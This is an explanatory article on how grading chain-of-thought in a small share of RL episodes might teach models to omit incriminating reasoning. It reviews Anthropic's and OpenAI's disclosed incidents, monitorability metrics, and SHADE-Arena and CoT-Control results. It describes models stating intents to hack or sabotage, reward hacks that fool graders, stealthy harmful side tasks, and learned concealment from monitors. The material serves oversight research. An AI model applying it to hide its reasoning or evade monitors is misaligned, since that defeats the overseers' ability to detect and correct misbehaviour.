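# How small a fraction of training episodes can reshape a model's reasoning habits

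## How rewards reach a model's reasoning, and what a fraction of episodes measures

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts. On a hard problem the trace can run to thousands of words of plans, false starts and checks. Developers use automated monitors to read traces, because a model that is about to misbehave often writes that it will. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, quotes traces with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the trace can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

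All of this depends on models continuing to write such things down. A model that loses points in training for an incriminating sentence may learn to omit the sentence without changing its behavior, so OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep reasoning traces away from the programs that score their models. In 2026 both companies disclosed that these programs had received traces in between about 1% and 8% of some models' training episodes. Researchers disagree about whether so small a share can change how a model reasons in general. The answer depends on how training converts scores into changes in the model, and on what the percentage measures.

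### From a score to an update

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely in future. An episode is one attempt at one task, ending in a score called the reward. The reward comes from a grader, which may be a simple program that runs tests on the model's code or a second language model that rates the attempt.

Much about the RL runs at OpenAI and Anthropic is secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model first makes several attempts at the same task, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every attempt:

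advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, it adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To prevent abrupt changes, a cap removes any gain from shifting the probabilities past a set limit in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *RePO* (2025), a proposed refinement of GRPO, aims to fix this weakness.

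For example, a model might make four attempts at a programming problem, two of which pass the tests. The trace for attempt A includes a remark that the solution might fail on large inputs. One grader checks only the tests, while another also reads the trace and subtracts 0.2 for the expressed doubt.

| Attempt | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward, trace also read | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
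| A: passes, trace voices doubt | 1 | +1.00 | 0.8 | +0.77 |
| B: passes, no doubt | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.21 |
| C: fails | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.99 |
| D: fails | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.99 |

The deduction does not turn A into a bad attempt. Training still makes A more likely, only by less than B, and over many tasks traces without doubts gain ground on traces with them. The advantages of B, C and D also shift, although their own rewards did not, because all four attempts share one average and one spread. (Since the formula divides by the spread, the same 0.2 would weigh more in a group whose scores otherwise agreed.)

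Real runs repeat this on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. That comes to about 5.3 million episodes.

### Why hiding the trace is not enough

When GRPO assigns a reward at the end of an attempt, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt gets the same advantage. The reasoning trace is part of the attempt, so training changes the probability of the reasoning tokens in every episode, whether or not the grader could read them. The grader's access affects why one trace earns more reward than another. If the grader scores only the answer, a trace earns reward by leading to a good answer. Korbak and colleagues compare traces in this case to the network's activations, which nobody supervises directly and which training shapes through their contribution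 to the result. A grader that reads the trace can also reward it for how it looks.

Exposure means that the grader had access to the trace, and pressure means that the trace changed the reward. Exposure can occur without pressure, for example when a grader receives the full transcript but runs only the unit tests. The training of DeepSeek's later model R1 combined several arrangements. Its helpfulness grader judged only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to minimise interference with the reasoning. Its safety grader read the whole response, including the trace, so exposure was complete, but the pressure depended on how often something in the trace changed the verdict. DeepSeek also deliberately put direct pressure on the trace by rewarding the proportion of its words that were in the target language, to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese.

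*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests testing for pressure directly by taking random episodes, altering only the trace, and scoring them again. If the score changes by more than the grader's ordinary randomness, the trace is influencing the score.

Removing the trace from the grader's input ends direct pressure, but other influences remain. The table already contains one. The grader that checks only the tests gives attempt A an advantage of +1, and with it the expression of doubt, which that grader never read. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this effect and derive an exact expression for it. For any feature that one can read off the text,

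change in the feature's average level = covariance of *w* and *s*

where *s* is how strongly an attempt shows the feature and *w* is the attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under natural selection. A feature that turns up more often in attempts that training reinforces will spread, even if the reward has nothing to do with it.

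Soubki and colleagues first checked this in an artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. They kept the reward fixed and varied how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with response quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They then trained a small, half-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. The equation closely tracked the change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. The equation is an identity, so it holds at any scale, but it doesn't reveal which features of a frontier model's traces correlate with reward. It does show that a grader that penalises a phrase adds a correlation between the phrase and the reward that the task itself did not supply.

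Rewards on the output can also affect the trace. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) distinguishes two mechanisms. First, the same weights produce both texts, so a habit that training instils in the answer can carry over to the reasoning. Second, if answers that avoid a subject tend to follow traces that avoid it, rewarding those answers also reinforces those traces. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, accordingly calls the boundary around the trace "porous", even though OpenAI's policy is to put no direct pressure on its style or content. Because training can affect even ungraded traces, the fair comparison for a run in which graders saw 8% of the traces is a run that still has these indirect influences.

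### Measuring whether a trace is informative

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is cheating. It depends on the monitor as well as the reasoning trace. For example, an honest trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. The trace doesn't have to be complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, a later post by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the trace.

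OpenAI's metric for monitorability, g-mean2, is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 episodes. A monitor reads the traces, flags 80 of the 100 cheating episodes, and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 honest ones. The true positive rate is 0.8 and the true negative rate is 0.9, so g-mean2 is 0.72. Flagging half the episodes at random would score 0.25, and flagging all of them would score 0 because the true negative rate would be zero.

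The reason for this choice is that training changes how often a model misbehaves, and that change alone should not affect a measure of monitorability. If the same model later cheats in only 10 of 1,000 episodes and the monitor is as good as before, g-mean2 stays at 0.72. The more familiar F1 score, which combines the share of cheating caught with the share of flags that are correct, would drop from 0.59 to 0.14, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the traces had become less revealing.

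Some properties have no label to check the monitor against. For example, if a prompt contains a hint and the model gives the hinted answer, a single attempt can't show whether the hint caused the answer. Guan and colleagues therefore compare attempts with and without the hint. If the model picks the hinted option 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without it, the hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, and a monitor that flags at least that proportion of them receives the maximum sensitivity score.

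### Habit and need

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model would write down an incriminating thought. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. The second is propensity, a tendency to think out loud even when the model could manage without it. Telling a user that a failed job succeeded takes little planning, so a model that first writes "I'll just say it worked" does so out of habit.

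The distinction matters for grading because a habit is easy to drop. If a grader penalises a sentence the model did not need, the model can omit it without doing worse on the task. If the sentence carried a step of the solution, the model loses the answer by omitting it, so the task reward favours keeping it. Redwood Research guesses that training against the trace mostly changes propensity. This fits the reasoning above, but it is a judgement rather than an experimental result.

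Monitoring can miss a thought even when a model needs its trace to solve the task, because the model may not need the trace for that particular thought (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*). A model diagnosing a patient might have to convert laboratory values in writing, while the patient's age affects the answer in a single pass through the network. Bürger and colleagues tested open models on difficult diagnoses and counted a trace as necessary only if the model would give the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it. Even in those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on one task, and the traces almost never mentioned its influence. They expect monitoring to become reliable for thoughts that take many consecutive steps. That is still a hypothesis, and much of what developers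 would like to catch, such as a passing preference or an unstated doubt, may not need many steps.

### What a percentage of episodes leaves out

A figure such as "8% of episodes" measures exposure, the share of episodes in which graders could read the trace. It is an upper limit on the share under direct pressure, which may be far lower. In a run of 1,000,000 episodes, 8% is 80,000. If the trace changes the score in 1% of those, 800 episodes were under direct pressure, or 0.08% of the run.

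Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's account of its own incident, does the same kind of sum. Graders could read the trace in 1.5% of the episodes for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review imagines that the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of those and that the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 episodes in every million. (The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too many.)

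The size of the score change also matters. Losing one point out of ten is a smaller change than falling from a pass to a fail. Redwood Research suggests comparing the spread of the score changes that the trace caused with the total spread of rewards. If the first is a ten-thousandth of the second, it estimates that training on a given number of episodes changes the reasoning about as much as training on a ten-thousandth as many episodes in which the trace fully determined the reward. The simplest theory of such training predicts this linear rule for small updates. Redwood's review offers no experiment that confirms the rule, but Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it.

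With group-based methods, the number of attempts affected also depends on how the episodes are distributed across groups. If the 800 episodes fell in 800 different groups of 16, they would alter the advantages of up to 12,800 attempts. But if they made up 50 whole groups in which every attempt lost the same amount, subtracting the group average would cancel the deduction and leave the advantages unchanged.

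The number of episodes under pressure also depends on the length of the run. With the same 8% and 1%, R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes would include about 4,260 under pressure instead of 800. A reader who knows the percentage but not the total cannot tell these cases apart, and Redwood Research notes that the scale of OpenAI's training is commercially sensitive.

An average over the run also doesn't show when the episodes occurred. In the second RL stage for R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead the model to exploit the grader. A change made late in training is followed by fewer updates that might undo it. Redwood Research makes this point about an earlier error at Anthropic, which exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Those episodes came near the end of training, and Redwood considers it plausible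 that they still affected the model's behaviour.

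## The training runs in which a minority of episodes graded the reasoning

The error near the end of training was one of a series. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that graders could see reasoning traces during the training of eight of its Claude models. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May 2026. Most of the details come from risk reports and from system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic revised some of the figures as it investigated further.

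### Anthropic's disclosures up to May 2026

The earliest case is Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the risk of harmful autonomous actions by the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. It acknowledged that graders had seen Opus 4's reasoning traces. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities, because Anthropic does not seem to have decided whether it wanted to avoid training against the trace. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models and reviewed the report, with clarifying the matter.

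On December 5, Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". The word "continued" seems inconsistent with the Opus 4 disclosure, made less than six weeks earlier, unless the practice began after Opus 4.

Claude Opus 4.6 had two separate problems. The first was an error that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training, which Anthropic reported in the model's system card in February 2026. Anthropic discovered the second two months later, while assessing a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

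Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected training environments, which are task set-ups with their own ways of computing the reward, all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of STEM problems. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considered some effect plausible. Before RL, Mythos Preview had also learned to imitate transcripts from older models, and filters that could read the reasoning had screened some of those transcripts. Anthropic listed this as a second exception to its rule against training on traces.

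The same technical error had affected Opus 4.6 and its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's later review of OpenAI's incident puts all three models at 8%, but Anthropic gave that figure only for Mythos Preview. (The sentence about the two older models ends in a footnote that says Anthropic removed some content to protect intellectual property.)

The exposed episodes all fell in three areas, so the exposed share of episodes in those areas must have been much higher than 8%. If the three areas made up a fifth of the run, for example, reward code could read the trace in 40% of their episodes. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog wondered whether the model's control over its trace now differs between these areas and software engineering, which the error did not affect. A difference would suggest that any effect stayed within the three areas. An equal change in both would fit a general change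 in habits, although it could also have another cause.

The same error affected 7.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's training episodes. Anthropic had reduced the share by the time its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared on May 28. Commenters on Redwood Research's post noted both cases and described Opus 4.8's exposure as much smaller.

### The August recount

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic gave new estimates of the share of episodes "with CoT leakage that were trained on", which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The estimates were 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. For two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the estimate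 was 2.7%.

These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic said it had more than once believed it had removed almost all the leaks, then found others. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%, according to a news report on the brokerage site Webull.

Strangely, the figures went down while the number of known leaks went up. The phrase "trained on" may partly explain this, because the earlier figures may have included attempts that the model generated but that never contributed to an update. But one uniform correction can't account for the change, because the figure for Mythos Preview fell by about a third and the figure for Opus 4.7 by about four fifths. The new numbers also don't strictly contradict the old ones, since a lower bound of 1.4% is compatible with a true share of 7.8%.

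The recount matters for comparing the models to see whether more exposure does more damage. Opus 4.7 had almost the same exposure as Mythos Preview in the earlier figures, but little more than a quarter as much in the later ones. No recent model on Anthropic's list had zero exposure and could serve as a control, so a comparison within the list is only between more exposure and less.

The figure for Opus 4.6 also affects how easily Anthropic could have caught the error. Redwood Research suspects, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the trace by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It argues that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed an 8% problem, and that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours. But if the true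 share for Opus 4.6 was close to 0.2%, a sample of 100 would have had only about an 18% chance of containing an exposed trace.

### OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI built an automated system to detect the grading of reasoning traces and ran it over past training runs. It found that graders had had access to the traces in some of the RL for recent models. These graders were language models, so they could react to anything in the reasoning. Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account, and OpenAI revised the text in response to its criticisms.

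For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes. It is unclear whether that means 1.5% of the whole run or only of the "portion of training which had CoT grading" that OpenAI referred to, which would be fewer episodes. Redwood cautiously assumed that the figure applied to all of the model's RL. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant, which OpenAI retrained as part of its investigation.

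Redwood had not expected this. In its earlier post about Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces free of such pressure, and noted that OpenAI's models were willing to write down their intent to misbehave. Its example came from o3, an older model, whose candid traces are weak evidence about what graders saw when its successors were trained. OpenAI itself needed an automated search to find out.

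| Model | Share first reported | August 2026 recount (lower bound) | Where in training | Tasks | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | – | – | – | – | Anthropic's pilot risk report, with help from METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | under 0.01% | 0.2% for the model | near the end | – | Anthropic noticed it and reported it in the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second error | – | 0.2% for the model | – | same error as Mythos Preview | risk update for Mythos Preview |
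| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | – | same error as Mythos Preview | risk update for Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 5.1% | – | computer use, office work, some STEM | risk update for the model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 1.4% | – | same error as Mythos Preview | Anthropic's disclosure for the model |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | much smaller than for Opus 4.7 | 0.27% | – | – | system card |
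| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | – | – | August risk report |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | – | – | – | automated scan of past runs |
| GPT-5.4 Instant | – | – | – | – | OpenAI's investigation |

### What the percentages leave unknown

Neither company has published the number of episodes behind its percentages. Redwood Research supposes that the training run for GPT-5.4 Thinking contained ten trillion tokens. At 1.5%, the affected grader would have scored 150 billion of them. Redwood thinks OpenAI's published comparison of graders could not rule out that access to the trace changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. In that case, 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.015% of the hypothetical run, would have been under direct pressure. Redwood considers it plausible that this exceeds all the RL in most published experiments on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

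The public accounts also omit the graders' instructions. These matter because a grader told to look only for a correct result will treat a confession in the trace differently from one told to assess the model's conduct. When Redwood's review appeared, OpenAI had not published how large the trace's effect on rewards was relative to their overall spread. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought it unlikely the grader had taught the model to stop mentioning power-seeking goals, but that they could not share their reasons.

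A reader who trusts OpenAI can take such assurances as evidence. Redwood found the company's case reasonable if it trusted OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" if it assumed that OpenAI had selected what to report. Its own view was between the two, and it mostly agreed with OpenAI that the incident probably did little harm.

### Did the exposed traces change the scores?

People disagree about whether the exposure put any pressure on the reasoning of Anthropic's models. One reader argued in the comments on Redwood Research's post that it did not. Computer use, office work and STEM problems have results that a program can verify, so the reward should depend on whether the model completed the task, whatever it thought along the way. On this view, the error was sloppy but harmless, but it would have been different in alignment training, such as an exercise meant to stop the model from lying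 to users, where the grader has a reason to care about the reasoning.

Other commenters disagreed. One thought it natural for a developer to include parts of its model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, in a grader's instructions, which would lead the grader to penalise a trace containing an intent to misbehave. Even a grader that scored only task completion might mark down an attempt whose trace contained a plan to cheat. Another objection was that the first reader had only assumed that these environments didn't involve a preference model, a model trained to score responses by how good they seem.

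Anthropic's statements support the objectors on this last point. In April, Anthropic wrote that the reward code with access to the traces had included preference models "in some cases", and that this would have applied some supervision to the reasoning. In the August passage that thezvi quotes, it described the exposed reasoning as "influencing the training signal during RL". So there was some pressure on the reasoning, though how much is still unknown. The first reader may be right about most of the affected episodes, since a script that only checks whether a file is in the right folder, for example, will give the same score whatever the trace contains.

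But even on verifiable tasks, the trace can affect the grade. Office work often ends in a memo or a slide deck, whose quality is hard to check with a script. Even on a STEM problem, a badly written script could search the whole transcript for the right number and reward a trace for containing it. In one of the reward hacks (ways of earning reward without doing the task properly) that Anthropic used to test its training monitors, the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it. If that grader could also read a trace full of doubts, it might well reject the answer. The model would then have an incentive to sound confident in its reasoning too, even though nobody had asked the grader to judge the reasoning.

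Because the fault lay in the environments, reward code in a faulty environment could probably read the trace of every attempt at a task. If Anthropic's algorithm compares attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, any pressure on the reasoning would come from differences between those traces. Suppose several attempts take the same forbidden shortcut and only one mentions it in its trace. If the grader fails that attempt and passes the rest, training reinforces taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

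## The case that weak, occasional grading leaves reasoning intact

Grading can teach a model to stop confessing only if confessions lower its scores. OpenAI investigated whether this had happened to its own models and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research mostly agreed.

The argument for this view has three parts: the graders barely used the traces, the models' measurable habits did not change, and models are poor at disguising their reasoning. The parts support one another. If OpenAI missed a weak influence on the scores, that influence should still have changed the traces somewhat. If tests of the traces missed that change too, a model that can't hide its reasoning on request seems unlikely to have learned to hide it from occasional small score deductions.

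### How much the graders used the trace

OpenAI's affected graders were language models, whose verdicts vary somewhat with the wording of their prompts. OpenAI compared the effect of letting a grader read the trace with the effect of slightly rewording the prompt of a grader that could not read it. Access to the trace changed the verdict about as often as the rewording did.

Redwood had thought beforehand that a large, easily measured effect was plausible. This comparison is good evidence against one, because if the graders had routinely failed attempts over something in the trace, the disagreement would have been easy to see.

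A small effect could still have gone unnoticed. Redwood supposes that graders with reworded prompts might disagree 3% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, a change of wording would then alter about 300 verdicts. The number would vary with the wording, so it would be hard to detect if access to the trace altered another 100. Redwood also thinks that evidence against a 1% effect leaves a notable probability of an effect of about 0.1%.

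The agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. A new wording might raise some scores and lower others more or less at random, while a grader biased against confessions would lower the score whenever it found one. Both could produce the same rate of disagreement, but only the biased grader would consistently discourage confessions. Redwood would prefer to see the average score difference across several wordings, as a share of the total spread of rewards. Averaging would remove much of the noise from wording.

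### Whether OpenAI's models changed

A small effect on the scores matters only if it changes the model. OpenAI used the score that Guan and colleagues developed to measure monitorability over the stages of training in which graders could see the traces, and found that monitorability stayed fairly constant. Because this compares a model with earlier versions of itself, differences between models can't explain the result. But the rest of the training continued at the same time and could have masked some damage. Monitors generally do better with longer traces, so a model that was learning to reason at greater length might have become easier to monitor.

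Repeating the training without the grading can address this problem, because both runs then include the rest of the training. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score was unaffected. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model of interest, so the cleanest evidence applies to that model only if grading affects the two models in a similar way.

OpenAI published scores for the finished GPT-5.4 Thinking model before it disclosed the error. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, averaged over 13 evaluations, the model's traces were slightly easier to monitor than those of GPT-5.2 Thinking and somewhat harder than those of GPT-5 Thinking. Two groups of tests showed substantial declines. One decline came entirely from an evaluation called Anti-Scheming. The other was in Memory, which tests whether a monitor can tell that a remembered hint influenced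 the answer.

OpenAI read the misclassified cases and attributed the errors mostly to the tests. In Anti-Scheming, the monitor often flagged behaviour as generally suspicious when the labelling program did not count it as the specific failure in question. That evaluation also had few cases of real misconduct from which to estimate the true positive rate. In Memory, many traces openly used the hint, but the labelling program marked the answer as unchanged, so the monitor's correct observations counted as false alarms. The model's traces were also much shorter than GPT-5 Thinking's on both evaluations.

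This explanation is plausible, especially for Memory, where the traces seem to have been candid. The Anti-Scheming result is harder to dismiss, because a model that had learned to keep quiet about its intentions might do worse on that kind of test. OpenAI decided to leave both evaluations out of future system cards until it had improved them. It later reported that the next model, GPT-5.5, was about as easy to monitor as the rest of the GPT-5 series, based on an average that no longer included either evaluation.

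The GPT-5.5 results also show how much an average can hide. On questions in which a patient suggests a diagnosis, the model became more likely to adopt the patient's suggestion while its traces treated the suggestion warily and did not cite it as evidence. OpenAI called this a genuine decline in monitorability, although the overall score was stable. (Nothing links this decline to graders having seen traces.)

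OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a reasoning trace. It applied various amounts of RL pressure to properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and these amounts were not enough to change them. In all but one experiment, more samples were under pressure than in any released model whose traces graders had seen, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI's own experiments are probably its best evidence. Published experiments tend to be tiny beside a frontier training run, so a null result might only mean that the pressure didn't last long enough. OpenAI knows the size of its own runs and could make its experiments large enough. It also compared numbers of samples, which avoids the ambiguity of a percentage. The comparison depends on how OpenAI counted the samples in the released models. Counting every exposed episode would be cautious, but if OpenAI counted only the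 episodes in which it thought the trace had changed the reward, the count is only as reliable as the comparison of graders.

Redwood found these experiments compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. It expects other properties to change at different speeds, and it would like to see similar experiments on rare mentions of misaligned intentions, which might not show up in an average score.

Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something else worrying. Even if that had happened, Redwood expected the traces to reveal a damaging action about as well as before, but to give less evidence about the models' motives, including motives they had not yet acted on.

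### Two Claude models with different exposure

Anthropic's releases allow a rough test, as a commenter on Redwood Research's post pointed out, although Anthropic did not publish a comparison of graders or retrain an affected model. According to the figures Anthropic first published, exposure fell from 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 0.1% for Opus 4.8. In two sets of tests, the traces of Opus 4.8 were not clearly more revealing, as they should have been if exposure did serious damage.

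One evaluation was SHADE-Arena, in which a model works on a long task and is also told to complete a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. Anthropic measures the stealth rate, the share of attempts in which the model completes the side task and the monitor's suspicion stays below a threshold. When the monitor could read the reasoning, the stealth rate was just over 1% for Opus 4.8 and similar for Opus 4.7. When it could not, the rate for Opus 4.8 rose to 12%, and the other Opus and Sonnet models had comparable rates. Reading the reasoning therefore still helped the monitor greatly with Opus 4.7, despite that model's exposure.

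The similarity between the two stealth rates is weaker evidence than it looks. Each rate comes from 75 attempts at each of 24 tasks, so 1% is about 18 successes, and most of them came from a single task. A large increase in stealth would have been obvious, but a moderate one could easily have been missed.

The other set used maths and physics questions with a few known solution paths. A language model judged how often the trace of a correct answer contained one of those paths, and Opus 4.8 was comparable to the other recent Claude models. This shows that the models still write down steps they need, but grading is more likely to remove what they don't need to write. Tests that add information to the prompt and check whether the trace reveals its influence would have been more relevant to that. Anthropic ran such tests, but the added information affected the models' behaviour too little for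 the results to be informative.

Another result from SHADE-Arena fits the three-part argument less well. Anthropic searched the traces for keywords to see how often models mentioned the side task in their reasoning, even though the models knew the monitor would read it. The table lists the results at maximum reasoning effort alongside Anthropic's August estimates of exposure.

| Model | Exposed episodes, August estimate (lower bound) | Attempts whose trace refers to the side task |
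|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | about 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | about 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | about 77% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | about 21% |

The more exposure a model had, the less often its reasoning referred to the side task. This is consistent with grading having taught the models discretion, but there are other explanations. With only four models, chance would produce this order one time in 24. Mythos Preview is the most capable of the four, and a more capable model may be better at following an instruction not to look suspicious. The pattern also depends on the August recount, which separated Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview.

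Anthropic's measure of controllability, a model's ability to change its trace on request, doesn't follow the same order. It was highest for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which are at opposite ends of the table, lower for Opus 4.7, and among the lowest for Opus 4.8. The drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 could mean that less grading left the newer model with less control over its trace, but something else must explain Opus 4.6's high score.

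Exposure is only one of the things that changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is better at software engineering and more honest about flawed code, and it reasoned more about graders during training than earlier models did. Whatever caused these differences might also have affected its traces, and could have cancelled out or mimicked an effect of exposure. Opus 4.8 also had some exposure. By the August estimates, Opus 4.7 had about five times as much, whereas the original figures implied 78 times as much. A proper test would train the same model twice and change only what the graders could see.

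### Whether models can disguise their reasoning

The third part of the argument rests on how well models can control their reasoning, so it doesn't depend on finding signs of the grading itself. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this controllability. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase, avoiding a word that is relevant to the problem, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

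OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and their scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding does not explain the low scores. According to The Decoder, stronger models also tended to discuss the instruction in their reasoning even when told not to, which a monitor could easily spot.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. OpenAI also used an automated search for prompts that would raise it, but the gains mostly did not carry over to new kinds of instruction.

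Larger models in two open-weight families complied somewhat more often, although the gain from size tapered off. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more RL training. The score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, dropped by more than a factor of ten during training.

This last result supports the case that occasional grading does little. In a run where graders saw 8% of the traces, the other 92% of the episodes rewarded whatever reasoning led to a good result. If such training generally makes traces harder to control, it may have counteracted anything the graded episodes taught. But a maths run on a small model is weak evidence. Training only on maths might also make a model worse at following instructions in general, so the drop may not be specific to its reasoning.

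GPT-5.4 Thinking showed no sign of having gained control over its traces. It complied in 0.3% of 10,000-character traces, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. At 50,000 characters, the rates were 0.3% and 0.5%. GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate was higher at one length and lower at the other, so the differences are probably noise.

Anthropic also tested models' ability to hide information by giving them a secret password, telling them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning, and having another model try to extract it. None kept the secret reliably over a long conversation. To check whether Opus 4.8 hid information in the wording of its reasoning traces, Anthropic trained one copy of the underlying model on about 9,000 of the original maths traces and another on paraphrases of them. The two copies performed about equally well, so any hidden code that the paraphrasing destroyed can't have contributed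 much to performance.

Anthropic tried to train Opus 4.8 to be stealthy. It collected attempts in which the model had completed a harmful side task, using tasks from outside the SHADE-Arena evaluation. It then removed the reasoning, kept the attempts that a monitor did not flag as suspicious, and fine-tuned the model on them. After this training, the model completed the side task in 52% of SHADE-Arena attempts, up from 20%, but its stealth rate rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%, which was not statistically significant. The training had made the model much more likely to attempt the side task but hardly better at concealing it. Several variants, including one that left the reasoning in the training data, did no better.

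The newest model in these tests, Claude Opus 4.8, came out in May 2026. In September, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better able to control its reasoning trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. This part of the argument therefore applies to the models in the incidents rather than to models in general.

### Following an instruction and learning from a reward

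Even for those models, low controllability is only indirect evidence about what grading can do. CoT-Control measures whether a model can change its trace when a user tells it to, whereas reward makes some of the traces a model already produces more likely.

If a grader fails the few attempts whose traces admit to a forbidden shortcut, the admissions may disappear without the model writing a misleading trace or knowing that anyone reads its reasoning. The model could score close to zero on CoT-Control both before and after this training.

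DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language could work in the same way, because some traces mixed languages more than others.

Many of the instructions in CoT-Control, by contrast, require things that a model rarely does unprompted. If almost no trace is entirely in lowercase, a reward for lowercase has almost nothing to reinforce. The same applies to elaborate disguises, such as a private code or a false line of reasoning that stays consistent for thousands of words, because a model would have to produce one by chance before a grader could reward it. Low scores are therefore reassuring about such disguises, but much less so about the omission of a single sentence that most traces already lack.

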